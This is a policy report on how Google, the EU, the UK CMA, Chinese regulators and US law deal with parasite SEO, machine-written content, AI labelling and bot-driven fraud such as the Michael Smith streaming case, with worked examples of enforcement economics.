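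OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment when the BBC asked about changes to how their chatbots handle such manipulation. A company can filter its sources without publishing a rule, and the gap between Copilot's 27.8% and ChatGPT's 7.3% suggests that the engines select pages quite differently. But a publisher excluded by an unpublished filter can't know what it did wrong or how to fix it. OpenAI also has less power over a publisher than Google does, because it can stop citing a site but can't take away the site's Google visitors or AdSense income.

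Courts may give these companies a stronger reason to check their sources. Techdirt reported in July 2026 that a Munich court had held Google directly liable for false statements in an AI Overview because the text was Google's own content, not just a list of results. Better filtering would not have prevented that mistake, because Google's AI had wrongly connected two publishers with scams, a connection that none of the pages it linked to had made.

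## EU and UK limits on Google's spam penalties

The Munich ruling concerned text that Google's own AI had written. Regulators in Brussels and London have gone further and restricted how Google ranks and penalises other people's pages. Their rules impose duties only on Google, and publishers' own legal duties are separate. In August 2026, Google stopped applying one of its penalties to searches in most of Europe. From December 17, it must give notice of some changes to its British results and normally answer appeals within three weeks.

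### Renting a trusted site's reputation

The European case is about site reputation abuse. A payday lender with a new website would struggle to reach Google's first page, but it can pay a university or a newspaper to host its loan comparisons, which then rank on the host's reputation. *Explaining site reputation abuse* (Rijo, 2026) cites a marketer's estimate that a placement costs from $600 to more than $2,000. At the $5 per 1,000 visits assumed earlier, a page funded by ads would need 120,000 visits to earn back $600. A lender that makes $50 on each loan would need 12 customers, so the practice mainly suits companies with something to sell.

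On March 5, 2024, Google announced a rule against publishing outside content mainly because the host site already ranks well. It announced the rule on scaled content at the same time, but gave sites two months to comply with this one. Hosting outside content does not in itself break the rule, and wire stories, reader forums and opinion columns are exempt. Google again has to infer a purpose from the pages, and its reviewers consider whether the section looks like the rest of the site, how good it is, who is credited and whether nearly identical pages appear elsewhere.

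Enforcement began in the first week of May 2024. Coupon pages run by CNN and three other American news publishers soon disappeared from the rankings, according to Rijo. *Forbes* and the *Wall Street Journal* avoided this by blocking Google from their coupon directories in advance. Google had also promised automated enforcement, but it used only manual actions because, according to Danny Sullivan, it wanted to be exceedingly careful.

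*Forbes* escaped at first, but on September 18, 2024, the marketer Lars Lofgren published an investigation of Forbes Marketplace, which he estimated made $300 million to $400 million a year from this tactic. A week later, Google rewrote its documentation, and the product-advice section Forbes Advisor began to disappear from results. The consultant Glenn Gabe counted 1.7 million searches for which it had dropped in the results or vanished. Google has never confirmed a manual action, so the timing may be a coincidence, but bad press also came shortly before Brown Brothers stopped publishing.

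At first, a publisher could defend itself by showing that it closely supervised the outside content. Google removed that defence in November 2024. According to Search Engine Land, content made under the host's oversight can now break the rule if its main purpose is to exploit the site's ranking. A publisher may therefore be penalised for a supplier's mattress reviews even if an editor checks every line, as Google now recommends for AI text.

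### The complaints to Brussels

Google extended its enforcement to Germany in January 2025. Many news sites had appeared in a search for Zalando discount codes, but their third-party content then disappeared from the top results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025). In April, the German media company ActMeraki complained to the European Commission that Google was penalising legitimate websites, as Profit's *German media group accuses Google of unfair search ranking penalties* (2025) reported. The Next Web's *Google offers EU concessions on news-search ranking* (2026) credits another complainant, the European Publishers Council, with starting the case.

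The publishers' arguments were mostly economic. Google was demoting their sections of sponsored articles and affiliate reviews, which Rijo (2026), in *Google drops parasite SEO penalties in Europe under Commission mandate*, describes as among the few parts of their business still growing.

On November 13, 2025, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, a law that places special duties on very large platforms. According to SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google*, Google Search had been bound by these duties since March 7, 2024, two days after Google announced its policy. The investigation concerns Article 6(12), which requires Google to offer business users, including publishers, fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions of access and a way to settle disputes. The Next Web cites Article 6(11)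 instead, but that article covers the data Google must share with rival search engines.

JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy* (2025) quotes the Commission's view that the policy seemed to affect a "common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites and content." Google replied the same day in *Defending Search users from "Parasite SEO" spam*. It argued that readers think they are dealing with a trusted website when they are dealing with whoever paid for the page. It also argued that companies that pay for a good position displace those that earned one, and said many smaller creators supported the policy for that reason.

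Google added that a German court had dismissed a similar claim and found the policy valid, reasonable and consistently applied. This is some evidence that the policy is defensible. But Google named neither the court nor the case, so the court's reasoning is hard to check, and a national court's ruling on a similar claim would not settle whether the policy complies with the Digital Markets Act.

Each side is right about some pages. A payday lender's page on a medical charity's site may well mislead readers, but discount codes on a newspaper's site probably don't, since few people imagine that reporters negotiated the discounts. Even so, the newspaper may displace an independent coupon site with better codes, and the Commission's case did little for the owners of such sites. PPC Land's *EU defends big publishers spam revenue while small sites burned* reports that Lofgren accused the EU of "defending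 media companies that sell out their brands". The article also complains that no regulator had looked into the harm Google's updates did to independent sites.

### What Google gave up

In May 2026, Google offered the European Commission changes but did not publish them in full. On July 23, the Commission fined Google €890 million in a separate matter, for favouring its own services in search and restricting app developers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*). Five weeks later, Google made concessions on its site reputation policy.

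The law allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, or about $35 billion on Alphabet's 2024 revenue of $350 billion. The July fine was about 0.3% of that revenue, so the maximum is a poor guide to Google's actual risk. Rijo suggests another motive, that Google preferred to design its own concession before the Commission could impose one.

According to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual actions under the policy have not affected results shown in the European Economic Area (the 27 EU countries, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein) since August 30. Google may instead separate the affected section from the rest of the site, so that it eventually ranks on its own. The penalty is unchanged elsewhere. Owners still receive a notice and can ask for reconsideration, and eligible sites can then go to mediation.

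A simplified score shows how separation differs from demotion. Let q be what a page would score on its own, b the boost it gets from its host and d the penalty. Then the page scores

- q + b with no action,
- q + b − d if Google demotes it, and
- q if Google separates it.

Suppose a page needs 50 points to reach the first page of results, the host's boost adds 30 and the penalty subtracts 60. A poor page that earns 30 points on its own scores 60 with no action, 0 after demotion and 30 after separation, so either remedy removes it from the first page. A better page that earns 55 points on its own scores 85 with no action, 25 after demotion and 55 after separation, so only demotion removes it. Google's real systems are far more complicated. But if Google separates sections reliably, the concession mostly helps pages that could have ranked without the host, which are also the pages whose demotion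 is hardest to defend.

However, the words "may" and "over time" give Google a lot of discretion. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, notes that Google has not said when it will separate sections or described what a site owner would see. If Google never separates a poor section, that section keeps its full boost in Europe.

Content agents gain little from the change. It covers only the site reputation policy, and Google can still demote a machine-written site in Europe under its rule on scaled content. If a supplier fills a newspaper's coupon section with 10,000 generated pages, the section no longer faces the site reputation penalty in Europe, but a reviewer could act against the same pages as scaled content. The change also does not affect Google's automated ranking systems. The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under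 its spam policy from Sunday* reports that this limit disappointed some publishers.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier welcomed "the repeal of this policy, which unfairly penalised publishers", according to *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Tuoi Tre News. "Repeal" is too strong, because the policy still exists and Google can still single out a section of a site in Europe. Regnier said the Commission would monitor how Google applies the new version. That seems to be the Commission's latest public position, and it has apparently not announced a formal end to the investigation.

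### Comparing results across the border

Google now treats the same page differently depending on the searcher's location. Researchers can therefore measure the penalty's effect by comparing results across locations, which is usually impossible because most changes to Google's rankings reach everyone at about the same time.

German-language searches would make a good test, since Germany is in the European Economic Area and Switzerland is not. Suppose a newspaper's coupon section gets 100,000 visits a month from Google in Germany and 10,000 in Switzerland, and Google then issues a manual action. Six months later, the section gets 60,000 monthly visits from Germany and 500 from Switzerland, while the rest of the site has lost 10% of its visits in both countries, perhaps because of a core update. Without the action, the section would probably have had about 90,000 and 9,000 visits. The action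 therefore reduced its German visits by a third and its Swiss visits by 94%.

In this invented case, two thirds of the German traffic did not depend on the newspaper's ranking strength, and demotion hid pages that many people would otherwise have found. If German visits had also fallen by 90%, Google could fairly say that the section had ranked mainly on borrowed reputation. A single site would not settle this. When traffic holds up in Germany, the section may deserve its ranking, or Google may not have separated it from the newspaper yet.

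The comparison could also test Google's claim that Europeans are "no less frustrated by parasite SEO" than other people. The claim would look stronger if German users started to abandon or complain about results more often than Swiss users after August 30, but only Google has those figures.

Nobody seems to have published rankings from both sides of the border since the change. A quick check would be to repeat the search for Zalando discount codes in Berlin and Zurich and see whether the news sites have returned in only one city. Site owners have better data in Search Console, where they can split their visits by country, but they would have to share it. The comparison may also become less informative over time. Google has less reason to issue manual actions against sites whose readers are nearly all in Europe, so the sites it does penalise may become less typical. British results become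 a less useful comparison on December 17, when different rules start to apply to them.

### The UK's fair ranking requirement

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took a broader approach than the Commission. It set rules for how Google changes its rankings and handles complaints about them, rather than objecting to a particular penalty. It imposed these rules on June 17, 2026, through a *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, to take effect six months later and last until October 2030. They cover unpaid results shown to people in the UK, including those in Discover and Google's AI answers.

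Google must rank pages by objective criteria. It may not consider whether a publisher buys its ads, has kept its content out of Google's AI features or has exercised legal rights against the company. The procedural duties are more specific:

| Event | What Google must do |
|---|---|
| A change that publishers can act on | Publish information at least 30 business days before it starts |
| Another significant change that Google can explain | Publish information at least 15 business days before it starts |
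| An appeal against a manual action | Give a substantive answer, normally within 14 business days |
| Manual exclusion of a site from the index | Offer a way to settle the dispute |
| Complaints about a change from 50 publishers within 30 business days of its full release | Send the details to the CMA within 15 business days |

The last duty is weaker than it looks. Once it has the complaints, the CMA expects to discuss with Google any harm to a British market, but it does not intend to second-guess the purpose of the change. Complaints about that purpose don't count towards the 50, and neither do complaints only about one publisher's position relative to another's. Air-purifier reviewers would have to argue that an update had damaged the market for reviews, which is harder than showing that each had lost readers.

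The threshold of 50 complaints may be easy to reach. A publisher is anyone who puts content on the web, and the CMA counts separate sites as separate publishers even when they have the same owner. Three people with 18 machine-written sites each could supply 54 complaints. They would gain little, since the result is a report that the CMA can ignore, but the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many people an update has hurt.

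Google considerably influenced the final text. The draft would have required Google to examine and publish the effects of its policies on British markets when complaints suggested harm. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) records that Google objected and that the regulator took over this work. The CMA also dropped a proposed independent audit and asked Google for an implementation plan. But it promised talks about policies that had drawn complaints, and Google had offered to discuss its site reputation policy. For now, manual actions that no longer apply in the Republic of Ireland still affect what British users see.

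### Whether spam updates need notice

A new spam policy clearly needs 30 business days' notice. The CMA cites the introduction of the site reputation policy as an example of a change that publishers can act on, and Google agreed. The same requirement does not clearly apply to updates to the systems that detect breaches of existing policies.

The CMA's draft definition covered any change made for a specific policy objective, with "preventing spam" as its example. Google questioned what this meant and asked the CMA to remove it, and the final definition leaves it out. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* do not mention spam updates. A publisher could argue that it can act on such an update by deleting its worst pages. Google could answer that the publisher should have deleted them already, and that better detection changes neither the policy nor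 the ranking criteria. A large spam update might still need 15 business days' notice if it causes significant shifts that Google can explain.

Even then, Google would not have to reveal much. The notes exempt information that could help people manipulate results or otherwise defeat the purpose of a change. Suppose Google's new system catches content agents because they publish at regular intervals. If Google disclosed this three weeks in advance, the agents' owners could randomise the timing in an afternoon. Google could instead announce that an update against scaled content will start on a certain date. Honest publishers would then know when to watch their traffic, while spammers would learn almost nothing useful. The exemption is for information and does not explicitly cover the notice itself, but Google might argue that even a date helps spammers.

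Google's recent behaviour doesn't settle the question. It announced its December core update on November 24. The 15-business-day notice period ends on December 15, so the update would comply if released after the rules take effect. But the December spam update began on December 8, nine days before Google had to give notice. The first spam update of 2027 will be a better test.

### Do notice and appeal weaken enforcement?

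Google told the CMA that systematic delays would expose British users to more spam and malware. Such delays would benefit the owner of a cheap site. In 30 business days, or six weeks, the example site would earn about $690, more than the $422 cost of building a replacement. In 15 business days, it would earn about $345.

Google has to give this notice only when it makes a new rule, and it can still enforce existing rules without warning. A content agent that breached the 2024 policy on scaled content in 2027 would get no six-week grace period. Google also voluntarily gave about two months' notice, longer than the British minimum, before enforcing its site reputation policy, and did so again in 2026 for a rule against sites that hijack the browser's back button.

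The site reputation case suggests that advance notice can lead some sites to comply before Google enforces a rule. *Forbes* and the *Wall Street Journal* blocked Google from their coupon directories before any reviewer had to act. Both had a valuable name to protect and a small section they could give up. Someone whose entire business breaks the new rule can't comply by giving up a small section, and will probably just keep collecting income for the last six weeks.

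Whether appeals help depends on how many guilty owners use them. Suppose Google penalises 1,000 sites and 50 of the penalties are mistakes. All 50 innocent owners appeal, as do a fifth of the other 950, and a second reviewer judges 90% of the appeals correctly. Google then restores 45 innocent sites and 19 guilty ones, which seems a good exchange. But an appeal takes little effort to write, and a language model can write it. If every guilty owner appeals, the same reviewer restores 95 guilty sites, more than twice the number of innocent ones.

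The British rules limit this danger because they don't suspend a penalty during an appeal, so an owner can't keep earning by filing one. They also leave a restored site subject to Google's automated systems, which may catch it later. An answer within three weeks could limit an honest publisher's losses to one bad month and prevent layoffs.

The greater weakness is that appeals probably don't cover most errors, because the right to an answer applies only to manual actions. Some publishers asked the CMA to include automated decisions, but it did not. Dispute settlement is narrower still and covers only sites that Google has manually excluded from its index.

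Neither the British requirement nor Article 6(12) restricts how an ad network treats publishers. Google can close an AdSense account without following any of these procedures, although losing the account may hurt a small site as much as a demotion.

### Rankings as free speech in the United States

American courts have so far treated Google's rankings as its own speech. Search King, an Oklahoma company, brokered ads on websites that Google rated highly, an early form of selling a site's reputation. In 2002, Google sharply lowered the company's PageRank, its score for a page's importance, and Search King sued. A federal court dismissed the case, *Search King v. Google*, in 2003. The court accepted that Google had acted deliberately, but held that a PageRank is an opinion that nobody can prove false, and that the First Amendment protects it as free speech.

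*e-ventures v. Google* was a harder case because Google had accused the publisher of breaking rules. In 2014, Google removed 231 of e-ventures' websites as "pure spam". e-ventures said Google's motive was commercial, since better unpaid rankings reduced the need to buy ads. In 2016, a federal court in Florida let the case proceed, reasoning that it was possible to check whether e-ventures had broken Google's published guidelines. If that view had prevailed, publishers might have been able to enforce Google's spam policies as promises. In 2017, however, the court ruled for Google without a trial. It compared the removal to a newspaper's decision about what to print and held that Google's motive did not matter.

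Both rulings come from trial courts, so other American courts don't have to follow them. Google also remains subject to competition law, as the order to open its ad systems to rivals shows. But under the rulings' reasoning, a publisher that Google removes by mistake has no right to notice, reasons or an answer, and depends on the reconsideration process Google chooses to offer. American publishers may still benefit from the British rules, because Google has to publish its notices where anyone can read them.

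## Laws that bind the publisher

Competition law limits how Google may treat publishers, but other laws apply to the publishers themselves. Governments can enforce these laws with fines and prison sentences, which no search engine can impose.

The earlier model found that even certain removal after a month would not deter an owner whose pages cost almost nothing. A fine can, because it may exceed everything the site has ever earned. Let R be the monthly income, F the fine and p the chance each month that the owner has to pay it. Even if the site cost nothing to build, its owner loses money on average when

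pF > R, or p > R/F.

The example site earns $500 a month. In the United States, the maximum civil penalty for a fake review is $53,088. A fine that large would make the site unprofitable on average if p, the monthly chance of being fined, exceeded 0.94%, or about one owner in 106. This is probably the best argument for state regulation, but it holds only if an authority can find the owner and collect the fine.

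### China's labelling rules

China's rules on labelling AI content took effect on September 1, 2025, and are probably the most thorough in the world. Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, describes the duties they place on each party:

- AI services must put a hidden mark in the metadata of everything they generate, with the provider's name or code and an identification number. They must also add a visible label if the content might confuse the public.
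- App stores must ask whether an app generates content and check that it can label its output.
- People who publish AI content must declare it.
- Platforms must look for hidden marks and label the posts that carry them. If a post has no mark or declaration but the platform's own software detects signs of AI, the platform must label it as suspected AI content.

Users may ask an AI service to leave out the visible label, for instance on a piece of digital art. The service must then explain the user's duties, keep a record for at least six months, and leave the hidden mark in place.

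The rules also cover text. The accompanying national standard allows a written or superscript "AI" as the visible label, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). The hidden mark is less useful for articles because it is in the file's metadata, which is lost when someone copies the words out of a chatbot. Platforms then have to rely on the publisher's honesty or on a text detector.

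A content agent could comply with the labelling rules by labelling every article it publishes. The rules set no limit on volume, don't require anyone to read the articles, and leave penalties to other laws.

### The regulator's campaigns

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, enforces the rules mainly through campaigns that last a few months. In April 2026, it announced one that also targeted "digital swill", meaning low-grade AI content with muddled logic or harmful values, according to *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) by Xinhua, the state news agency. Targeting such content goes beyond labelling and is closer to Google's rule on scaled content, but because the regulator decides which values are harmful, it can also use the campaign for censorship.

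The official totals are large:

| Campaign | Items removed | Accounts penalised | AI products, websites or apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 960,000 | 3,700 | 3,500 |
| Unlabelled AI content, reported February 2026 | 543,000 | 13,421 | not given |
| AI misuse, first phase, from April 2026 | 6 million | 26,000 | 14,000 |
| AI misuse, second phase, to September 2026 | 5.61 million | 49,000 | 2,400 |

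The first row comes from Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) and the second from TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). The figures for the two later phases come from *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社.

These totals are weak evidence about labelling because they mix unlabelled posts with impersonation, violent videos and content that harms children, and only the February campaign was mainly about missing labels. They are also small compared with the number of posts people publish. The two phases of the 2026 campaign removed about 11.6 million items in roughly four months, while the social network Rednote alone receives over 9 million posts a day, or about 1.1 billion in the same time. Most of those posts presumably break no rule, so the ratio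 isn't a detection rate, but it gives an idea of how much the campaigns could have missed.

The regulator's notice on the second phase, reprinted in 中国网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), groups its example cases into seven types. In one type, accounts on WeChat, Weibo and Douyin promoted software that closely resembles content agents. The software runs a social media account as if a person were behind it, comments on other people's posts, and produces large amounts of near-identical text.

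The regulator has also acted against the companies that make the tools. In April 2026, it punished ByteDance, which owns Douyin, for labelling failures at the video editor Jianying, the app Maoxiang and the website Jimeng AI, according to Invezz's *China flags ByteDance platforms over AI content labelling violations* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reports that the measures included inquiries, warnings, orders to fix the problem and penalties for the individuals responsible. Neither report mentions a fine. In May, the regulator ordered platforms to make labelling a compulsory step in publishing short videos, according to Xinhua's *China mandates content labeling for short videos* (2026).

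### What outsiders found in China

Independent evidence on compliance is scarce and mostly anecdotal. After the February campaign, a researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI videos on Rednote. Qian still found many there and on WeChat in early June, during the next campaign. Nobody seems to have taken a random sample of Chinese posts and counted the missing labels.

The labeling rules are easy to evade. A screenshot of an image doesn't keep the original's metadata, and sellers on Taobao, a shopping site, offer to remove visible labels. Jimeng AI itself gave paying customers output without the visible label. That may be legal if the company keeps the required records, but it makes the exemption a paid feature.

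Platforms also put AI labels on human work. Writers on Rednote and Weibo complained that following a popular template was enough to get their posts flagged, and some digital artists livestreamed themselves drawing to prove they had made the pictures. The Chinese rules set precise sizes for visible labels but no minimum accuracy for detection, so a platform can formally comply while using a poor detector.

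Rednote's own enforcement went much further than the state's. It dealt with more than 800,000 AI-run accounts from January to April 2026, while the regulator penalised about 75,000 accounts of all kinds across the whole Chinese internet over both phases of its campaign. The counts may not be comparable, since Rednote's could include mild restrictions. Pressure from the regulator may also have encouraged Rednote to act. But Qian attributes much of Rednote's effort to its business, which depends on people believing they are talking to other people. Platforms that earn more from extra traffic have less reason to be strict. The network of paid accounts that Tang and colleagues mapped, mostly on Bilibili and Baijiahao, was still publishing in September 2026.

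### Europe's exception for reviewed text

The European Union's AI Act comes closer than any other major law to regulating content agents directly. Under Article 50(4), anyone who professionally publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The duty doesn't apply if a person or company holds editorial responsibility for the text and it has gone through editorial control or human review, which a content agent's output by definition lacks.

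The European Commission's guidelines interpret "public interest" broadly. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* lists politics, justice, public health and consumer safety, as well as cultural, financial and scientific developments open to public debate. A page on how long boiled eggs keep might count because it concerns food safety, but a page on how to peel them presumably wouldn't. To qualify for the exception, the review must be substantive, and a publisher loses the exception if AI makes material changes after the reviewer has approved the text. SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* says correcting spelling and grammar with AI doesn't trigger the duty, because the guidelines treat it as standard editing.

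An authority could test a claim of human review better than Google can, because it can ask for staff lists and editing records, while Google sees only the published page. If a company publishes 5,000 articles a month and says that people review them all, the work would take 500 hours at ten articles an hour, or about three full-time reviewers. If the reviewers also check facts and manage only two articles an hour, the company would need about 16. Records showing only one part-time editor would cast doubt on the claim.

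The exception gives publishers a financial reason to hire reviewers only when a label would lose them more revenue than a review costs. An example page with ten visits a month earns five cents, so a $2 review would take 40 months to pay for itself even if a label drove away every reader, and labeling the page makes more sense. A news article with 10,000 visits earns $50, so a review is worthwhile if a label would put off more than 4% of readers. The exception therefore gives publishers a reason to review popular articles, but almost no reason to review the thousands of obscure pages that make up most of a content agent's output.

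### Which European duties apply now

The duties to disclose deepfakes and public-interest text have applied since August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an EU package that amended the AI Act, postponed rules on high-risk systems but did not change these two duties. The Council adopted the package on June 29, according to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me*.

It did postpone part of another duty in Article 50. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output, including text, so that software can recognise it. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026, a grace period that is now over. If the marks survive copying and editing, a search engine or ad network could use them to find machine-written sites much more cheaply than with a text detector. A mark hidden in the choice of words can survive copying, but a thorough rewrite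 by another model may remove it.

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 50 against publishers. No authority seems to have announced a fine under it yet, but it has applied for only four months. The Act also covers publishers outside the EU if people in the EU use the output, though fines against them may be harder to collect.

emailexpert, a trade site, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, however, the Act sets the maximum at whichever is lower. The example site takes in $6,000 a year, and 3% of that is $180. Even if an authority fined the owner $180 every month, the site would still earn $320. A media group with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of €60 million, but it probably employs editors already. The law threatens the publishers that can most easily comply and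 hardly threatens the cheapest content agents.

### Labels in practice

The best test of European labelling so far covers images and video. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) collected posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026. Three of the researchers examined a sample of 500, and at least two people judged each post. They found 43 deepfakes among the posts from searches on subjects such as war and elections, and the platforms had labelled only 14 of them (33%). With so few deepfakes, the margin of error on that share is about 14 percentage points.

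The researchers also uploaded 59 files made with ten AI tools. The platforms labelled 36 of them (61%), although most of the files carried machine-readable marks. They also stripped most of the original marks, so a video that someone downloads and reposts elsewhere may no longer carry them.

These results are still somewhat better than earlier ones. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found no label on 58% of AI content on TikTok in one round of collection and 41% in another. It found only one label that TikTok itself had added. By August 2026, all four platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested added some labels automatically. The two studies used different samples and definitions, so the improvement is hard to measure.

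Text has no equivalent system. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on platforms, suggests that the largest platforms mark deceptive images, audio and video, but that passage doesn't mention text. If a website publishes an AI-written article about vaccines without a label, Google isn't clearly expected under the Act to notice and add one.

Critics also object that nobody reads labels, but the evidence is mixed. The 2025 study found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite other studies in which labels reduced engagement, and others in which labelling only some content made people more likely to believe misleading posts that had no label. If labels reduce engagement, honest publishers lose readers to those who break the law. Otherwise, labels do publishers no harm but also give them no reason to pay for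 a reviewer.

### America's rule on fake reviews

The United States has no national law like Article 50, but a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule against fake reviews took effect on October 21, 2024. The rule prohibits reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience with a product, including reviews attributed to people who don't exist. It also covers reviews by company insiders who hide their connection to the company, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*.

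This rule could cover some content written for AI answers. A mattress maker that generates 100 testimonials from invented customers could face penalties of up to $5.3 million if each testimonial counts as a violation. The rule applies much less clearly to a generated list of the ten best mattresses that claims no personal experience. The mattress maker is easier to find than the owner of an anonymous website, because it has to take orders and deliver mattresses.

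The FTC has used the rule very little. On December 22, 2025, it sent warning letters to ten companies it didn't name. In August 2026, KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) still described these letters as the first coordinated public warning. The FTC based them on consumer complaints and information from the companies. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026) points out that the letters do not establish that anyone broke the rule.

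Ten letters in 14 months is far too few to deter the owners in the model. To fine one in 106 of the 3,006 AI news sites on NewsGuard's list each month, an authority would have to issue about 28 fines. Most of those sites may never publish a fake review, but the figure gives an idea of the work involved.

In 2024, the FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of generating detailed reviews that had no basis in what the user had typed. A settlement barred the company from selling a service for generating reviews, but the FTC set that order aside in December 2025, the same month it sent the letters.

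### The case against Michael Smith

Criminal law can do more. Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, used bots to play AI-generated songs on Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music, and collected more than $8 million in royalties. He set up accounts with fake email addresses, bought family subscriptions and ran the bots on cloud computers. At times, he had as many as 10,000 accounts streaming (Compton, 2026, *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M*).

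In October 2017, Smith emailed himself an estimate of 661,440 plays a day and $1,207,128 a year, or half a cent a play, according to the indictment as reported in Music Business Worldwide's *This US musician allegedly generated $10m using bots*. But he owned too few songs. The platforms would probably have noticed 661,440 daily plays of one song, while the same number spread across 10,000 songs would come to only 66 each. In 2018, he began working with the chief executive of an AI music company and a music promoter, who helped him obtain hundreds of thousands of songs. "We need to get a TON of songs fast," he wrote to two partners that December, to get around the platforms' fraud checks.

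A music distributor flagged Michael Smith's streams as abuse in March 2018 and threatened that October to remove his releases, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects one type of royalty for American songwriters, later questioned how he could produce so much music. Smith and his representatives denied using AI. The collective withheld its payments, but he kept collecting other royalties until 2024.

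Prosecutors charged him in September 2024, almost seven years after the email. He pleaded guilty on March 19, 2026, to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries up to five years in prison, and agreed to forfeit the $8 million (Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*). On October 6, Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026).

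Prosecutors had sought a sentence of close to four years. Cooke (2026) reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that music industry groups told the court people commit this kind of fraud partly because they see little legal risk. Smith's lawyers replied that the publicity was already a deterrent and that he had not really harmed other artists. The second claim is weak because streaming services divide a share of their revenue among rights holders, so each dollar he took left less for the others.

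That system also helps explain why the platforms were slow. Fake plays mainly cost other musicians money, while the platforms still received Smith's subscription fees. An ad network has a similar problem when it earns a share of the revenue from a bad site. The platforms had reason to be suspicious in 2018 but most of the payments continued, so the case is poor evidence that private companies act faster than the state.

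The Smith case is also a limited precedent for automated publishing, because his crime was faking the listeners. If people had chosen to play the same songs, prosecutors would have had no such fraud to charge. The same is true of a content agent with real visitors. An agent that buys bots to view its ads is much closer to what Smith did, and wire fraud law could apply to its owner.

In March 2024, before the American court acted, a Danish court sentenced a man to 18 months for a similar fraud, in which he used bots to play 689 tracks. An appeal court raised the sentence to 24 months.

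### What happened with email spam

The CAN-SPAM Act, an American law on commercial email, has been in force since January 2004. Like Article 50, it allows the conduct but requires honesty about it. Companies may send unsolicited advertising if they use truthful sender details and subject lines, include a postal address, and stop within ten business days of a recipient's request. The FTC, the states and internet providers can sue, but ordinary recipients can't.

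Established companies mostly obeyed the CAN-SPAM Act. In 2005, the FTC tested large online retailers and found that 89% honoured all of its requests to stop emailing. But when MX Logic, an email security company, checked samples of spam in 2004, it found that about 97% broke the law. The criminologist Alex Kigerl analysed about two million spam emails in *CAN SPAM Act: An Empirical Analysis* (2009) and found no observable effect of the law on the amount of spam.

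Filters did much better. In 2005, the FTC also posted new email addresses online and counted the spam they received over five weeks. Accounts without a filter received 8,885 messages. The same number of accounts at two providers with filters received 1,208 and 422, which suggests that the filters blocked about 86% and 95% of spam. By 2015, Google said that spam made up less than 0.1% of the mail in an average Gmail inbox.

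Filters hid spam from readers but didn't get rid of it. In *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues took over part of a network of infected computers and redirected its pharmacy advertisements to a harmless copy of the shop. Nearly 350 million emails led to 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,700, or less than $8 per million emails. Spammers could tolerate this return only because sending cost so little, much as the owner of a content agent can tolerate thousands of unread pages. Nearly half of all email was still spam in 2024, according to the security company Kaspersky.

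Large penalties can be hard to collect. In 2009, Facebook won a $711 million judgment against Sanford Wallace, a well-known spammer, under CAN-SPAM and other laws, but said it did not expect to receive most of the money. He went to prison in 2016 for spam he sent in 2008 and 2009. The FTC has had more success with companies it can find, such as Verkada, a security camera maker that agreed in 2024 to pay $2.95 million over its marketing emails and other complaints.

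The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the law was never meant to prohibit unwanted email. It also left providers free to filter as they liked. A stricter law might have done more, but it too would have been hard to enforce against senders who hid their identity or lived abroad.

### Finding the owner and making platforms check

A false name on an article doesn't necessarily protect the site's owner from the state, because an ad network has to know where to send the money. An American court can order Google to hand over an AdSense customer's details, which could identify the owner, whereas domain seizures left counterfeiters free to move their shops. Such an order is less effective if the owner uses a front company or a foreign ad network, and a government still needs help from the owner's country to enforce a fine there.

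Governments could require ad networks to verify publishers' identities and keep the records. Music distributors already use such checks against streaming fraud. Honest publishers would lose some privacy, and a journalist who criticises a government might have good reason to object. The rule could apply only to publishers above a certain income, but owners could then avoid it by splitting their sites among several accounts.

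Slow procedure is harder to fix. Courts move slowly partly because they hear both sides before punishing anyone, a protection that sites demoted by mistake did not have. Slow punishment can still deter people if the penalty is large and likely. But Smith had nearly seven profitable years before prosecutors charged him, and anyone considering the same fraud in 2020 would have seen no American convictions for it.

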